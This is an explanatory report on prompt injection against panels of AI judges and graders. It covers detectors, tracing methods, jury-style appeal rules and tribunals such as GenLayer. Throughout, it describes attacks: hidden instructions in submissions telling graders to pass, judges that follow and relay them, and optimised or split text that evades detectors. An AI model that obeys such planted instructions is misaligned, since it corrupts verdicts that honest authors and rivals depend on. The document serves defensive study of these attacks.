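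The judges' ordinary errors already overlap. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores, depending on the test set. Those figures include agreement on correct scores, so they don't measure shared error alone. But when the researchers looked only at whether each judge came close to the reference score, the correlations were still between 0.45 and 0.53. At that level, three judges provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

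### Sealed votes or discussion

Sealed votes close one of the four routes, because no panellist can pass an instruction to another before voting. They also prevent a panellist that ignored the instruction from learning that most of the others voted differently. Carro and colleagues found that panellists in the minority change their answers more often, so a panellist that was right to ignore the instruction may still switch to the majority's answer during discussion.

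In the invented case, the hidden line may have led C and E to vote pass in the first round. The rest of the panel outvoted them until the discussion led B to vote pass too. B may have trusted the line more in C's message than in the submission because it appeared to come from a colleague.

Discussion can also help a panel resist injected instructions. If one panellist writes that the submission contains an instruction addressed to the graders, the others can disregard that instruction. If the panellists only cast sealed votes, without discussion, the one that notices can correct only its own vote. Suppose each of five panellists independently has a 30% chance of noticing. At least one will notice in about 83% of cases.

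Which effect is stronger probably depends on the models and on the instructions in their prompts for handling outside text. Results for independent judges don't settle the question. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether panels that discuss their scores fail in the same way as panels that don't.

An operator can get much of the benefit of discussion without the risk by having the harness ask each panellist for a sealed vote and, in a separate field, for any passage that seems to address the grader. A person would read these passages before any discussion begins. Some would be false alarms, such as examples quoted in papers on prompt injection. A panellist that follows an instruction in the submission may also fail to report it, so this check works best alongside the detectors that some operators run on the submission.

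If the panellists discuss the case after their first vote, the operator could have a person review every verdict where the discussion reverses the majority. In the invented case, this rule would have triggered a review when the vote changed from 3–2 against to 3–2 in favour, whatever the cause.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

He and Yu's system is unusual in treating the judges themselves as a target. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, an AI agent proposes a change to a cloud system, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups, and a panel of "validators" must approve it before anything happens. He and Yu warn that an attacker could place instructions for the validators in the proposal or its supporting evidence, both of which they have to read. They propose several safeguards:

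- **Diversity:** The panel must combine different model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. Without better evidence, the system treats errors within one family as highly correlated, up to ρ = 1.
- **Isolation:** Each validator runs in a temporary sandbox without network access. The control system fetches the data it needs in advance and supplies them as a read-only file.
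- **Signed votes:** A validator's signature covers its vote and the hashes of the proposal and evidence, so nobody can reuse the vote for another proposal.
- **Weights and thresholds:** A vote's weight depends partly on the validator's record, and the model's own claim of confidence does not set it. Riskier changes need stronger approval.
- **Vetoes:** Validators in certain roles can block a change by themselves.

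These safeguards protect against different things. Isolation stops a validator from fetching a hostile web page, but the validator still reads the proposal, which could contain an injected instruction. A signature shows which validator voted, but a validator that follows an injected instruction still signs its vote. Weighting votes by past reliability could make matters worse if the attacker influences the most trusted model. Diversity and vetoes are most likely to help, because the attacker then has to influence several dissimilar models, including every one that can veto.

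He and Yu tested the system as a whole on 500 invented infrastructure scenarios. A single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios. The results are encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but they don't show that the safeguards resist injection, because they cover unsafe changes in general and include no separate rate for instructions aimed at the validators.

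A grading panel could give each panellist a veto, so that work passes only if all of them agree. If each of five panellists independently followed a hidden request for a pass 80% of the time, all five would do so in about 33% of cases, compared with 94% for a majority. But if each panellist recognises good work 70% of the time, only about 17% of good submissions would pass. An attacker who wants a rival to fail would also need to influence only one panellist. A narrower veto would harm honest authors much less. A panellist could use it only by quoting a passage that seems to command the graders, and a person would then review the case.

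## How can an injected instruction be detected and traced?

An operator can look for an injected instruction before a verdict counts, or afterwards if someone disputes it. Early checks have to be quick and raise few false alarms because they run on every submission, while later checks can take several minutes each because they run only on disputed verdicts.

### Comparing what people see with what models read

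The instructions hidden in preprints in 2025 were written in white or tiny letters that a person reading the page does not see. A judge model still receives them because it reads text that a program extracts from the file. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary PDF tool can extract such an instruction along with the rest of the paper.

A harness can use the same difference to find hidden text. It turns each page into an image, reads the image with character-recognition software, and compares the result with the extracted text. It flags any sentence that appears only in the extracted text for a person to review. The comparison doesn't need a language model, which an instruction in the submission could manipulate.

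Some honest files will fail this check. Scanned documents often carry an invisible text layer so that people can search them, and images may have written descriptions for blind readers. The phrases that ICML's organisers hid in submissions would trigger it too. The check also misses any instruction in ordinary type, such as one in an appendix that no human reviewer opens. It can't be used when authors paste plain text into a form, because there is no second version to compare.

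### Perplexity filters and model-based detectors

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is above a set threshold. It can catch attack text that a program has optimised, which often looks like gibberish. A windowed filter measures short stretches separately, so that a long normal text doesn't hide a brief odd passage. Neither filter is likely to stop a fluent sentence that asks for a passing grade.

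Another way to detect an attack is to ask a language model whether the text contains one. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct version, known-answer detection, in which a model is told to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the string, something in the text has probably diverted it. DataSentinel, a later detector, uses a model trained specifically for this test.

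In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several defences using RobustJudge, their framework for testing judge models. The judges rated machine translations, and without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

| Detector | Attacks that still succeeded | Harmless inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 28% | 43% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 22% | 40% |
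| Asking a language model | 27% | 67% |

Even the most lenient of these detectors rejected a third of the harmless inputs, so none of them is reliable enough to reject submissions automatically. Acceptance rates varied widely between the six translation directions, with standard deviations of 23 to 30 percentage points. A detector might therefore do much better on English essays, but an operator would have to test that.

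Li and colleagues also tested defences that change what the judge reads instead of screening it. Putting markers around the submission, repeating the grading instructions after it, and warning the judge about attacks each preserved more than 92% of normal scoring, but none reduced the attacks' success. Splitting the submission's words into unusual pieces cut successful attacks to 17% but preserved only 30% of normal scoring.

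### CourtGuard

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) uses a panel of three models to detect injected instructions. One model argues that an input is harmless, another argues that it is an attack, and a third reads both arguments and decides. Wu and Maslowski compared the panel with a single classifier model on 5,000 attacks from a public competition and 330 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks.

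| Model | Attacks caught, single model | Attacks caught, panel | Harmless prompts accepted, single model | Harmless prompts accepted, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 74% | 58% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 60% | 15% | 91% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 26% | 99% | 99% |

With Gemma and Llama, the panel raised fewer false alarms than the single model but missed many more attacks. Wu and Maslowski noticed that the single model often seemed to assume its answer from the start, whereas the panel's judge had to consider a case for each side. A defence lawyer can probably find something to say for almost any text, which would explain both the fewer false alarms and the missed attacks. But Wu and Maslowski had adjusted the prompts using only Gemma and 19 examples, so Llama's poor result may be partly due to prompts that didn't suit it.

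Debate may not be the best use of computing time. On a third test set, CourtGuard classified 55% to 71% of inputs correctly, and the single models 64% to 76%. Sentinel, a much smaller model built only to detect injection, scored 97.6% on that set according to its developers, and took about 0.02 seconds per input.

### Counterfactual evaluation

All these detectors examine the submission. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, test instead whether the judge's verdict depends on the answer key. They look for blind attacks, which are submissions written without using the right answer that win approval whatever the right answer is. In symbols, where q is the question, â the submission and a the key:

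Judge(q, â, a) ⊥ a | q, â

This means that once the question and the submission are fixed, changing the key doesn't affect the verdict. The test has three steps:

1. The harness gives the judge the question, the true key and the submission, and asks whether the submission is right.
2. If the judge approves, the harness replaces the true key with an unrelated false one, tells the judge to treat it as the only correct answer, and asks again.
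3. The harness compares the two verdicts.

One question in the experiment asked which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics. An honest answer of "Salt Lake City" should pass when the answer key is "Salt Lake City" and fail when the key is "penguin". If the judge approves a submission under both keys, its verdict did not depend on the key.

| Verdict with the true key | Verdict with the false key | Decision |
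|---|---|---|
| Approve | Reject | Correct answer |
| Approve | Approve | Attack |
| Reject | Either | Wrong answer |

The second call is needed only for submissions that pass the first, so the check at most doubles the cost of grading.

Liu and colleagues took 600 questions from six public test sets covering subjects such as school maths, trivia and reading comprehension. For each question they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which restated the question in slightly different words without answering it. They chose this attack over a direct command because modern models had resisted direct commands fairly well in early trials.

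| Judge | Attacks approved with the true key alone | Attacks detected with both keys | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 598 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 588 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 571 | 19 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 466 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 243 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | about 200 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 451 | 375 |

Counterfactual evaluation worked very well with OpenAI's stronger models and poorly with three of the others. Fewer attacks worked on GPT-3.5-turbo than on the stronger models, but 127 passed both checks as correct answers. Llama approved 502 of the 600 wrong answers when given the true key, so its verdicts hardly depended on the key even without an attack. The method can't distinguish an attack from a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the key. An operator should therefore test it on honest work first and replace any judge that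 flags many correct answers.

The wording of the prompts also affected the results. The standard prompt told the judge to approve a submission that "aligns with the question", and a restated question arguably does. The counterfactual prompt added that this applied to paraphrases too. So the experiment partly measured whether each judge could recognise a paraphrase and follow that rule. It doesn't show how well the method detects an injected command. Every judge tested is also now at least one model generation old.

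The same logic should apply to commands, though. If an instruction makes a judge approve regardless of the key, the judge will also approve when given the false key. The check will miss any instruction the judge ignores, however obvious it is.

On a panel, the harness can run the check on each panellist separately, which also shows which of them the submission influenced. However, checking more panellists produces more false alarms. GPT-4o flagged about 3% of correct answers. If five such panellists erred independently, about 15% of correct answers would get at least one flag. Requiring two flags would cut that to about 1%, though the rate would be higher if the panellists tend to err on the same items. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false keys to reduce the effect of a poorly chosen one.

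### Grading without an answer key

Essays and research papers have no answer key to replace, so an operator would need to change something else that should affect the mark, such as the marking scheme. A history essay graded against a scheme for a biology essay should lose most of its marks. If it keeps them, the mark doesn't depend on the scheme.

This comparison is less clear than the one with keys, because clear writing earns some marks under almost any scheme, so the operator would have to look at how far the mark falls. If honest essays usually drop from around 7 out of 10 to between 1 and 4 after the swap, an essay that still gets 7 deserves a closer look. The test would be useless with vague marking schemes, since swapping one for another would change the mark little.

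The operator could also have the harness grade both the original essay and a copy with its evidence removed or its paragraphs shuffled. The copy should get a lower mark unless the mark depends on an injected instruction that is still in the text. In pairwise comparison, the harness could pair the submission with a text that human graders have already rated as far better. If the submission still wins, either the judge favored it for some unusual reason or an instruction in the submission influenced the judge.

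These substitutes are only suggestions, and each could fail for reasons unrelated to attacks. For example, some judges give nearly everything a 7. An operator could try each method on a few hundred essays known to be honest and keep the one that produces the fewest false alarms.

### How many alarms are real?

Most submissions contain no injected instruction, so most of the submissions that even an accurate detector flags are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an instruction, and a detector catches 95% of them (its recall) but also flags 5% of the honest submissions. It would flag about 50 honest submissions and 9 or 10 that contain an instruction.

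| | Submissions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 10 | 9.5 |
| Honest | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or about 16%, are real. If one submission in 1,000 carried an instruction, about 2% of alarms would be real. An operator who rejected every flagged submission would reject about 50 honest ones along with the nine or ten that carry an instruction.

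A person can check 59 alarms in about five hours at five minutes each, and much faster if the detector points to a passage. The operator could also run a second detector on the flagged submissions. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would leave about nine real alarms and two or three false ones, so nearly 80% would be real. The improvement would be much smaller if both detectors reacted to the same trigger words.

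A lower false-alarm rate doesn't always make alarms more reliable. At the rates in CourtGuard's tests, if one input in 100 were an attack, about 6% of the single Llama model's alarms would be real, compared with about 3% of the Llama panel's. The panel raised fewer false alarms than the single model, but its real alarms fell by a larger proportion. Ordinary submissions contain fewer trigger words than the harmless prompts in those tests, so both percentages would probably be higher in practice.

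### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

When someone doubts a verdict, a reviewer can use context traceback to find which passages of the input led to it. The obvious method is leave-one-out, in which the reviewer removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the judge is to give the same verdict.

Suppose a submission has four passages, and the judge votes pass with probability 0.9 if it reads a hidden instruction and 0.1 if it doesn't. If only passage 2 contains the instruction, removing that passage lowers the probability by 0.8, and removing any other changes nothing. But if passages 2 and 4 both contain it, removing any single passage leaves at least one copy in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and leave-one-out gives every passage a score of 0.

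Shapley values avoid this by testing each passage in different combinations with the others. The score of passage i is

φ(i) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)]

where n is the number of passages, the sum covers every set R of the other passages, and v(R) is the probability of the verdict when the judge reads only R. The formula is easier to follow as an average over orderings. The reviewer adds the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each addition raises the probability. Passage 2 comes before passage 4 in half of the orders and adds 0.8 each time. In the other half it adds nothing, so its average is 0.4.

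| Passage | Leave-one-out, instruction in passage 2 only | Leave-one-out, instruction in 2 and 4 | Shapley, instruction in 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Four passages have only 16 combinations, but each added passage doubles the number, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values this way for a whole research paper. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by searching in groups. It scores up to ten groups of passages, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until only single passages remain.

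The tests used documents that averaged between 10,000 and 18,000 words, each with an instruction inserted five times. Each method listed the five passages it ranked as most responsible. Precision, the share of those passages that contained part of the instruction, was 17% to 21% for leave-one-out and 94% to 98% for TracLLM. TracLLM took between 6 and 11 minutes per document.

A much simpler method did almost as well. It gives the model one passage at a time, with no other context, and measures how likely the model is to produce the recorded output. Its precision was also 94% to 98%, and it took about five seconds. It fails when two passages produce the output only in combination, but it would be a sensible first step in ordinary cases.

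Asking the model which passages supported its answer had a precision of only 21% to 25% in the same tests. The model was small, and a stronger one might do better. But an attacker can also inject an instruction to cite the wrong passage.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace, a later method from the same laboratory, uses the attention weights that a language model already computes as it generates text. For each new token, these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. The reviewer gives a model the submission together with the recorded verdict, then reads off the attention weights from the verdict's tokens to each passage.

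Averaging the attention over a whole passage works poorly, for two reasons. Most of a passage's attention goes to a few tokens, often punctuation marks, and the rest is largely noise. Duplicated instructions also share the attention between them, so each copy looks less important than it is. AttnTrace has a step for each problem:

1. It scores a passage by averaging only its five most attended tokens.
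2. It draws a random 40% of the passages, calculates the scores and repeats this 30 times with new draws. A passage's final score is its total over all the draws divided by 30.

The sampling often separates the copies of a duplicated instruction. In a long document with two copies, about 60% of the draws that include one copy leave out the other. The remaining copy then gets the attention that the two would have shared.

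On the question set HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached 0.95 for both precision and recall, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 8 seconds instead of 135. The planted texts in that test were false documents, not commands. With injected instructions, the gain was mostly in speed:

| Test set | Precision, TracLLM | Precision, AttnTrace | Recall, TracLLM | Recall, AttnTrace | Time, TracLLM | Time, AttnTrace |
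|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 404 s | 22 s |
| NarrativeQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 645 s | 44 s |
| QMSum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 359 s | 19 s |

Recall could not reach 1 in many of these cases because each method identified only five passages, and the five copies of an instruction could spread over more than five.

The developers of closed models don't give outsiders the attention weights, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to trace outputs that closed models had written. For GPT-5's outputs, AttnTrace found 92% of the contaminated passages. The attack had worked on GPT-5 in 60% of cases, but it never worked after the researchers removed the five passages with the highest scores.

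Removing a passage and rerunning the judge matters more than Llama's attention scores, which show only what would explain the output if Llama had written it. GPT-5, the original judge, might have responded to something else. A reviewer should treat Llama's ranking as a list of candidates, then remove the top passage and run GPT-5 again.

AttnTrace also traced a hidden instruction in a real paper. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word online paper containing the instruction, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. They divided the paper into 100-word passages and used Llama to trace the review. The trace took 36.2 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first. The test covered only one paper, and the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would have recommended rejection without the instruction.

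AttnTrace ranks passages even in an honest submission, so a high rank isn't evidence of an attack. Someone still has to read the top-ranked passages or run a detector on them. A detector can work much better on these passages than on the whole document. When DataSentinel was given long documents whole, it flagged every clean one. When it was given only AttnTrace's three top-ranked passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the successful attacks, depending on the kind of attack.

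### PromptLocate

PromptLocate searches the text for the injected instruction and does not use the verdict. It first splits the text into segments wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning. It then uses a detector trained on fragments to find the shortest opening stretch of text that the detector classifies as contaminated, and marks the last segment of that stretch. It sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the detector classifies the remaining text as clean. Finally, it searches near the marked segments for material that the instruction told the model to work on. Such material tends to make the text after it less predictable.

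On short texts, the method located the injected passages with precision and recall of at least 0.95 across seven kinds of attack. It took about 11 seconds per text on average and needed no access to the judge model, so a reviewer could use it on a panel of only closed models.

| | TracLLM | AttnTrace | PromptLocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Which passages led to this output? | Which passages led to this output? | Which passages contain an injected instruction? |
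| Needs the judge's output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model it runs on | The judge, or another model in its place | The judge if its attention weights are available, otherwise an open substitute | A small model trained as a detector |
| Can find planted false information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical time | 2 to 11 minutes | 6 to 44 seconds | 11 seconds on short texts |

PromptLocate seems to work poorly on long submissions. When Wang and colleagues ran it on long documents, about 93% of the tokens it marked as injected were clean. Their explanation, that its detector had not been trained on long texts, is plausible, though they were testing a competitor to their own method. For a research paper, a reviewer could use AttnTrace to pick out a few passages and then run a detector on those.

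Jia and colleagues also tried to identify who had planted an instruction. They took 30 products with seven honest reviews each and added three malicious reviews to each product, which together were meant to make a model's summary say the product was of poor quality. PromptLocate, treating each review as a segment, wrongly flagged at most 1% of the honest reviews and missed 2% to 4% of the malicious ones. Each flagged review could then be traced to the account that posted it. A panel's operator could trace an instruction in the same way when the judges consult web pages or shared documents that many people can edit.

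### Attackers who adapt

Published detection rates usually come from attacks written without the detector in mind. A real attacker may know which detector a panel uses and revise the text until it passes. Results against such attackers are mixed, and much of the evidence comes from people testing their own defences.

Wang and colleagues optimised an attack to change a model's output while drawing as little of the model's attention as possible. AttnTrace still found the planted text every time the attack succeeded, perhaps because text that gets no attention can do little to influence the output. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces worked slightly better for the attacker. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it named five passages and 88% to 98% when it named ten, but more than half of those ten passages had not been planted.

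Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks against the steps of PromptLocate. The attacks made it somewhat less accurate, with scores between 0.84 and 0.96 for how closely its result matched the injected instruction. But they assumed that a detector had already flagged the text, and they point out that PromptLocate doesn't search text that the detector misses.

A commercial judging service on Alibaba's cloud platform fared worse when Li and colleagues attacked it with only a customer's access. Standard attacks had little effect, but text they had optimised by computer got past the service's defences and raised the scores. Wu and Maslowski didn't test CourtGuard against adaptive attacks. They quote a manager at the security company Gray Swan AI as saying that attack is typically "winning against defense".

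Besides limiting resubmissions, operators can keep submissions and scan them again when better detectors appear, so an author's hidden instruction that goes unnoticed this year may still be found later. These experiments don't account for this later scanning.

### Present, followed, decisive

An auditor can find that an injected instruction was present, that a panellist followed it, or that it changed the verdict. Each finding needs different evidence.

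The auditor needs only the text to show that the instruction was present. In the invented case of the five panellists, the reviewer established this by finding the hidden line in the submission. The stored inputs would also show which panellists received it.

The presence of an injected instruction is weak evidence that a panellist followed it. In the product-review experiment, all 30 sets contained the malicious text, but the model's summary mentioned poor quality for only 9 products under one kind of attack and 17 under the other. To find out whether a panellist followed the instruction, the auditor can run that panellist many times with it and many times with a neutral sentence in its place. Counterfactual evaluation is quicker when there is an answer key, and AttnTrace can help the auditor choose which text to test.

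A panellist may follow an injected instruction without changing the verdict. If the instruction turns a 4–1 pass into a 5–0 pass, the submission would have passed anyway. Li and colleagues similarly note that an attack can raise a score by too little to change a decision. An instruction can also change the verdict when no panellist follows it, because a panellist that notices it may mark the submission down for cheating, and good work could then fail.

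To test the verdict, the auditor has to run the whole panel again from the first vote. The panellists then write new messages, so a version of the line that C had passed on would disappear too. The results might look like this, with 20 runs of each version:

| | With the hidden line | With a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| C votes pass in the first round | 18 | 17 |
| E votes pass in the first round | 16 | 4 |
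| The panel passes the submission | 13 | 4 |

In this example, the line strongly influenced E and made little or no visible difference to C's first vote. It raised the panel's pass rate by 45 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 18 to 72. The 40 runs would take 600 calls, because each of the five panellists votes, sends a message and votes again, while finding the line might have taken a single call.

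## Who can challenge a panel's verdict, and what happens next?

In the invented case of the five panellists, the hidden line may have helped the submission to pass, so its author has no reason to complain. Suppose the pass also gave the author the last available place on a course, and a rival applicant just missed out. To overturn the verdict, the rival has to know that a panel made it, and someone has to examine the record for her because the submission isn't hers. She also needs a ground the operator accepts, a standard of proof she can meet and a remedy that would change the result.

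Notice may be the hardest of these to get. She can't ask about a hidden line she doesn't know about, and an operator that finds one has little incentive to tell the people who lost out. The operator could promise in advance to tell anyone who would have had a place if a disputed verdict had gone the other way, which in this case is one person.

### Grounds for a challenge

| Ground | Evidence | Usual remedy |
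|---|---|---|
| The harness recorded a vote wrongly | The raw answer differs from the stored vote | Correct the vote and count again |
| The operator applied the wrong rule | The published rule gives another result from the same votes | Count again |
| A panellist relied on a false statement | The submission contradicts a panellist's message | Run the panel again without that message |
| A panellist treats one group worse | Changing the name on the submission changes the vote | Replace the panellist and review its other verdicts |
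| Outside influence reached the panel | The stored inputs contain an injected instruction | Depends on the standard of proof |

A reviewer can settle the first two grounds without calling a model. An operator will probably not want to accept "the panel judged badly" as a ground, since every losing party could use it. British universities usually refuse appeals that dispute only an examiner's academic judgement. Refusing such appeals is harder to justify when nobody has measured the panel's accuracy on that kind of work.

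### Two standards of proof

If the rival alleges outside influence, the operator could require her to prove that the hidden line changed the verdict. Or it could require her to prove only that the line reached the panel, and overturn the pass unless someone shows that the line made no difference.

American jury law has a precedent for this presumption of harm. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), someone told a juror during a tax evasion trial that he could profit from a verdict in the defendant's favour. The juror reported this to the judge, who told the prosecutors but not the defence. The FBI investigated, and the judge and prosecutors concluded that the remark was a joke. The defendant learned about the incident from newspapers after the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about a pending case is presumed prejudicial. The government then has a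 heavy burden to show that the contact was harmless, at a hearing that includes the defendant.

The offer in *Remmer* favoured the defendant, but the Court worried about how an FBI investigation during the trial would affect the juror. A hidden line can likewise harm the person who wrote it.

Later decisions weakened the presumption. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), the Supreme Court said the remedy for alleged bias is a hearing where the defendant can prove actual bias. Since *United States v. Olano* (1993), federal appeals courts have disagreed about how much of *Remmer* survives. Rule 606(b) bars courts from asking jurors how the contact affected their votes, so many courts ask how it would have affected an average juror. The operator of an AI panel can test how the contact affects the actual panellists.

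In the invented re-runs, the panel passed the submission in 13 of 20 runs with the hidden line and in 4 of 20 with a neutral sentence in its place. At most 4 of the 13 passes would have happened anyway, so at least 9, or 69%, depended on the line. If the rival must show, as in an ordinary civil case, that the line more likely than not changed the verdict, she seems to have done so.

However, with 20 runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval for that minimum share is wide, from 22% to 88%. With 80 runs of each version and the same pass rates, it would run from 51% to 81%, just narrow enough to lie entirely above half. Those runs would take 2,400 calls, which the operator would have to make or pay for because the rival has no access to the submission.

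Under a presumption of harm, she would need only the stored inputs, which show that the line reached the panellists. The operator could not rebut the presumption with these re-runs. Even if the panel had passed the submission in 13 of 20 runs with the line and 13 of 20 without it, the interval for the difference in pass rates would extend 30 points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 175 runs of each version, or 5,250 calls in total.

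The choice of standard matters most when nobody can re-run the panel. If the developer has retired C's model, neither the rival nor the operator can prove whether the line changed the verdict, so the rival loses under the first standard and wins under the second. The presumption therefore gives operators a reason to keep full inputs and to test close verdicts while the models are available.

It also has drawbacks. If 1% of 50,000 submissions a year contained an instruction, and each led to a challenge that the operator answered with 40 full runs, the panel would make 300,000 extra calls a year, or 40% of its normal total. An author who expects to fail could also plant an instruction to get a second hearing.

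Two limits would remove most of these problems. Nobody could invoke the presumption over text they had planted themselves, and it would apply only when the panel's verdict matched the instruction. With those limits, the presumption seems the better rule for panels, because the operator chooses the models, keeps the record and can run the tests. The hardest cases would be those where an author denies planting the line and nobody can show who did.

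### Internet Court and GenLayer

Some automated tribunals already have appeal rules. Internet Court, for example, handles disputes between AI agents that have made a deal, such as whether one delivered the work the other paid for. Its verdicts come from GenLayer, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers). The computers that check each transaction, called validators, use language models to decide questions of judgement, so they serve as the panellists.

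The agent instructions in Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) describe a test version that uses play money. One agent, Party A, writes a statement to be judged, guidelines for the jury and rules for the evidence. Party B accepts the terms. If they later disagree about the outcome, each may submit evidence once, as plain text. The jury finds for A, finds for B, or returns "undetermined".

An undetermined verdict pays Party A, even though under one set of sample guidelines neither party prevails. Under the same guidelines, the jury should lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous, so anything that confuses the jury hurts Party B, including irrelevant or misleading text in A's evidence. B should check this rule before accepting, because the instructions don't list any command for appealing afterwards.

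Both sides' evidence, the verdict and one text of reasoning are readable on the blockchain. Internet Court lists no command for reading individual votes or identifying the validators' models. A losing party who wanted to claim that one panellist had followed an instruction would have to look for proof in GenLayer's own data.

GenLayer keeps votes sealed at first. One validator, the leader, proposes a result, and GenLayer states that the others "execute independently and submit encrypted votes", which they reveal later. Validators can still follow the leader in some cases. An April 2026 preview of GenLayer's documentation describes a cheaper mode in which they only check whether the leader's result meets set criteria, so they read that result before they vote.

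Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, anyone can appeal during a limited period called the finality window. Appellants must post a bond, which they get back with a reward if they succeed and may lose if they fail. The page doesn't give the bond's amount. The appellant, the original user or a third party must also cover the transaction fees, and the appeal may not go ahead if they aren't fully covered.

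A bond discourages hopeless appeals, but also reasonable ones from people with little money or weak access to the evidence. If $100 is at stake and the bond is $50, an appeal is worth making only if its chance of success is above one in three, ignoring fees and rewards.

GenLayer picks five validators at random for the first decision and 11 on the first appeal, according to *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*. The number roughly doubles with each round, so juries of 23 and 47 would follow. GenLayer's documentation is inconsistent about who sits on the larger jury. The overview describes a fresh set of validators, while the appeals page describes new validators joining the original ones. This matters to an appellant because, if six newcomers join five validators who voted unanimously and none of those five changes its vote, all six newcomers have to vote the other way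 to overturn the result.

TokenPost reports that each transaction takes about 100 seconds and that final rulings typically come within 30 minutes. Once the appeal window closes, the result is permanent, so a party who discovers a month later that the other side's evidence contained a hidden instruction can no longer appeal.

### Does a larger jury correct a tainted verdict?

GenLayer bases its appeals on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, adding independent jurors makes a majority more reliable if each juror is usually right, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. Likewise, adding validators makes a majority more likely to follow an injected instruction if each validator usually follows it, and less likely if each usually doesn't. This table assumes that each validator reads the same text and independently follows the instruction with the probability shown.

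| Chance that one validator follows it | Majority of 5 follow it | Majority of 11 | Majority of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

So an appeal helps against an instruction that most models would ignore and makes matters worse against one that most would follow. The table assumes that models err independently, but their errors are correlated, so a larger jury would help less in the first row than the table shows. An appellant usually can't tell which row applies before paying the bond.

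GenLayer's *Universal Attacks*, an older page, acknowledges that one input can mislead different models and proposes several defences. Random selection stops an attacker from knowing which validators will be chosen, but this offers little protection if the instruction hidden in the input works on most of them. Other validators also check the leader's output, although they may read the same instruction.

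The more promising defence is "greyboxing", in which validators clean the input before a model reads it. According to GenLayer, the methods include paraphrasing, splitting words differently and filtering by perplexity, and each validator should use different settings. This could make the validators' mistakes less alike, which is necessary for a larger jury to help. But unusual word splitting also disrupted normal scoring in tests by Li and colleagues. Paraphrasing is risky in a dispute over what a contract says, because the exact words may be the evidence.

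GenLayer's *Prompt Injection* advises developers to limit free text from users, restrict the permitted outputs and consider human review for critical decisions. Internet Court restricts outputs to three possible verdicts, but it can hardly limit free text, because each party uses it to argue its case, with up to 10,000 characters in the sample agreement. Removing the passage that contains the injection before the appeal would help an appellant more than adding validators, but neither set of instructions provides for this.

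### Objection and the journalists it judged

Objection judged people who had not chosen to take part. Aron D'Souza, the lawyer who had helped coordinate the lawsuit that closed Gawker Media, launched it on 15 April 2026 with money from the investors Peter Thiel and Balaji Srinivasan. Customers could pay to challenge a claim in a news article, and Smith (2026), in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, put the fee at $2,000 to $15,000. Customers did not have to be the subject of the article, according to an opinion piece in Salon.

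Investigators gathered evidence and gave the journalist a chance to reply. La Notizia's *Objection, la startup di Thiel che giudica il giornalismo con l’IA* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google then assessed the evidence claim by claim, under instructions to act as average readers. The result counted towards the journalist's "Honor Index", a public score for integrity and track record.

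Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter was the first target. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* excerpts his account of an email he received on 21 April about an article he had published five years earlier. According to the email, he could upload evidence and suggest his own interpretation of the allegation. It linked to a page with a countdown clock. Baum replied that his publication stood by the article.

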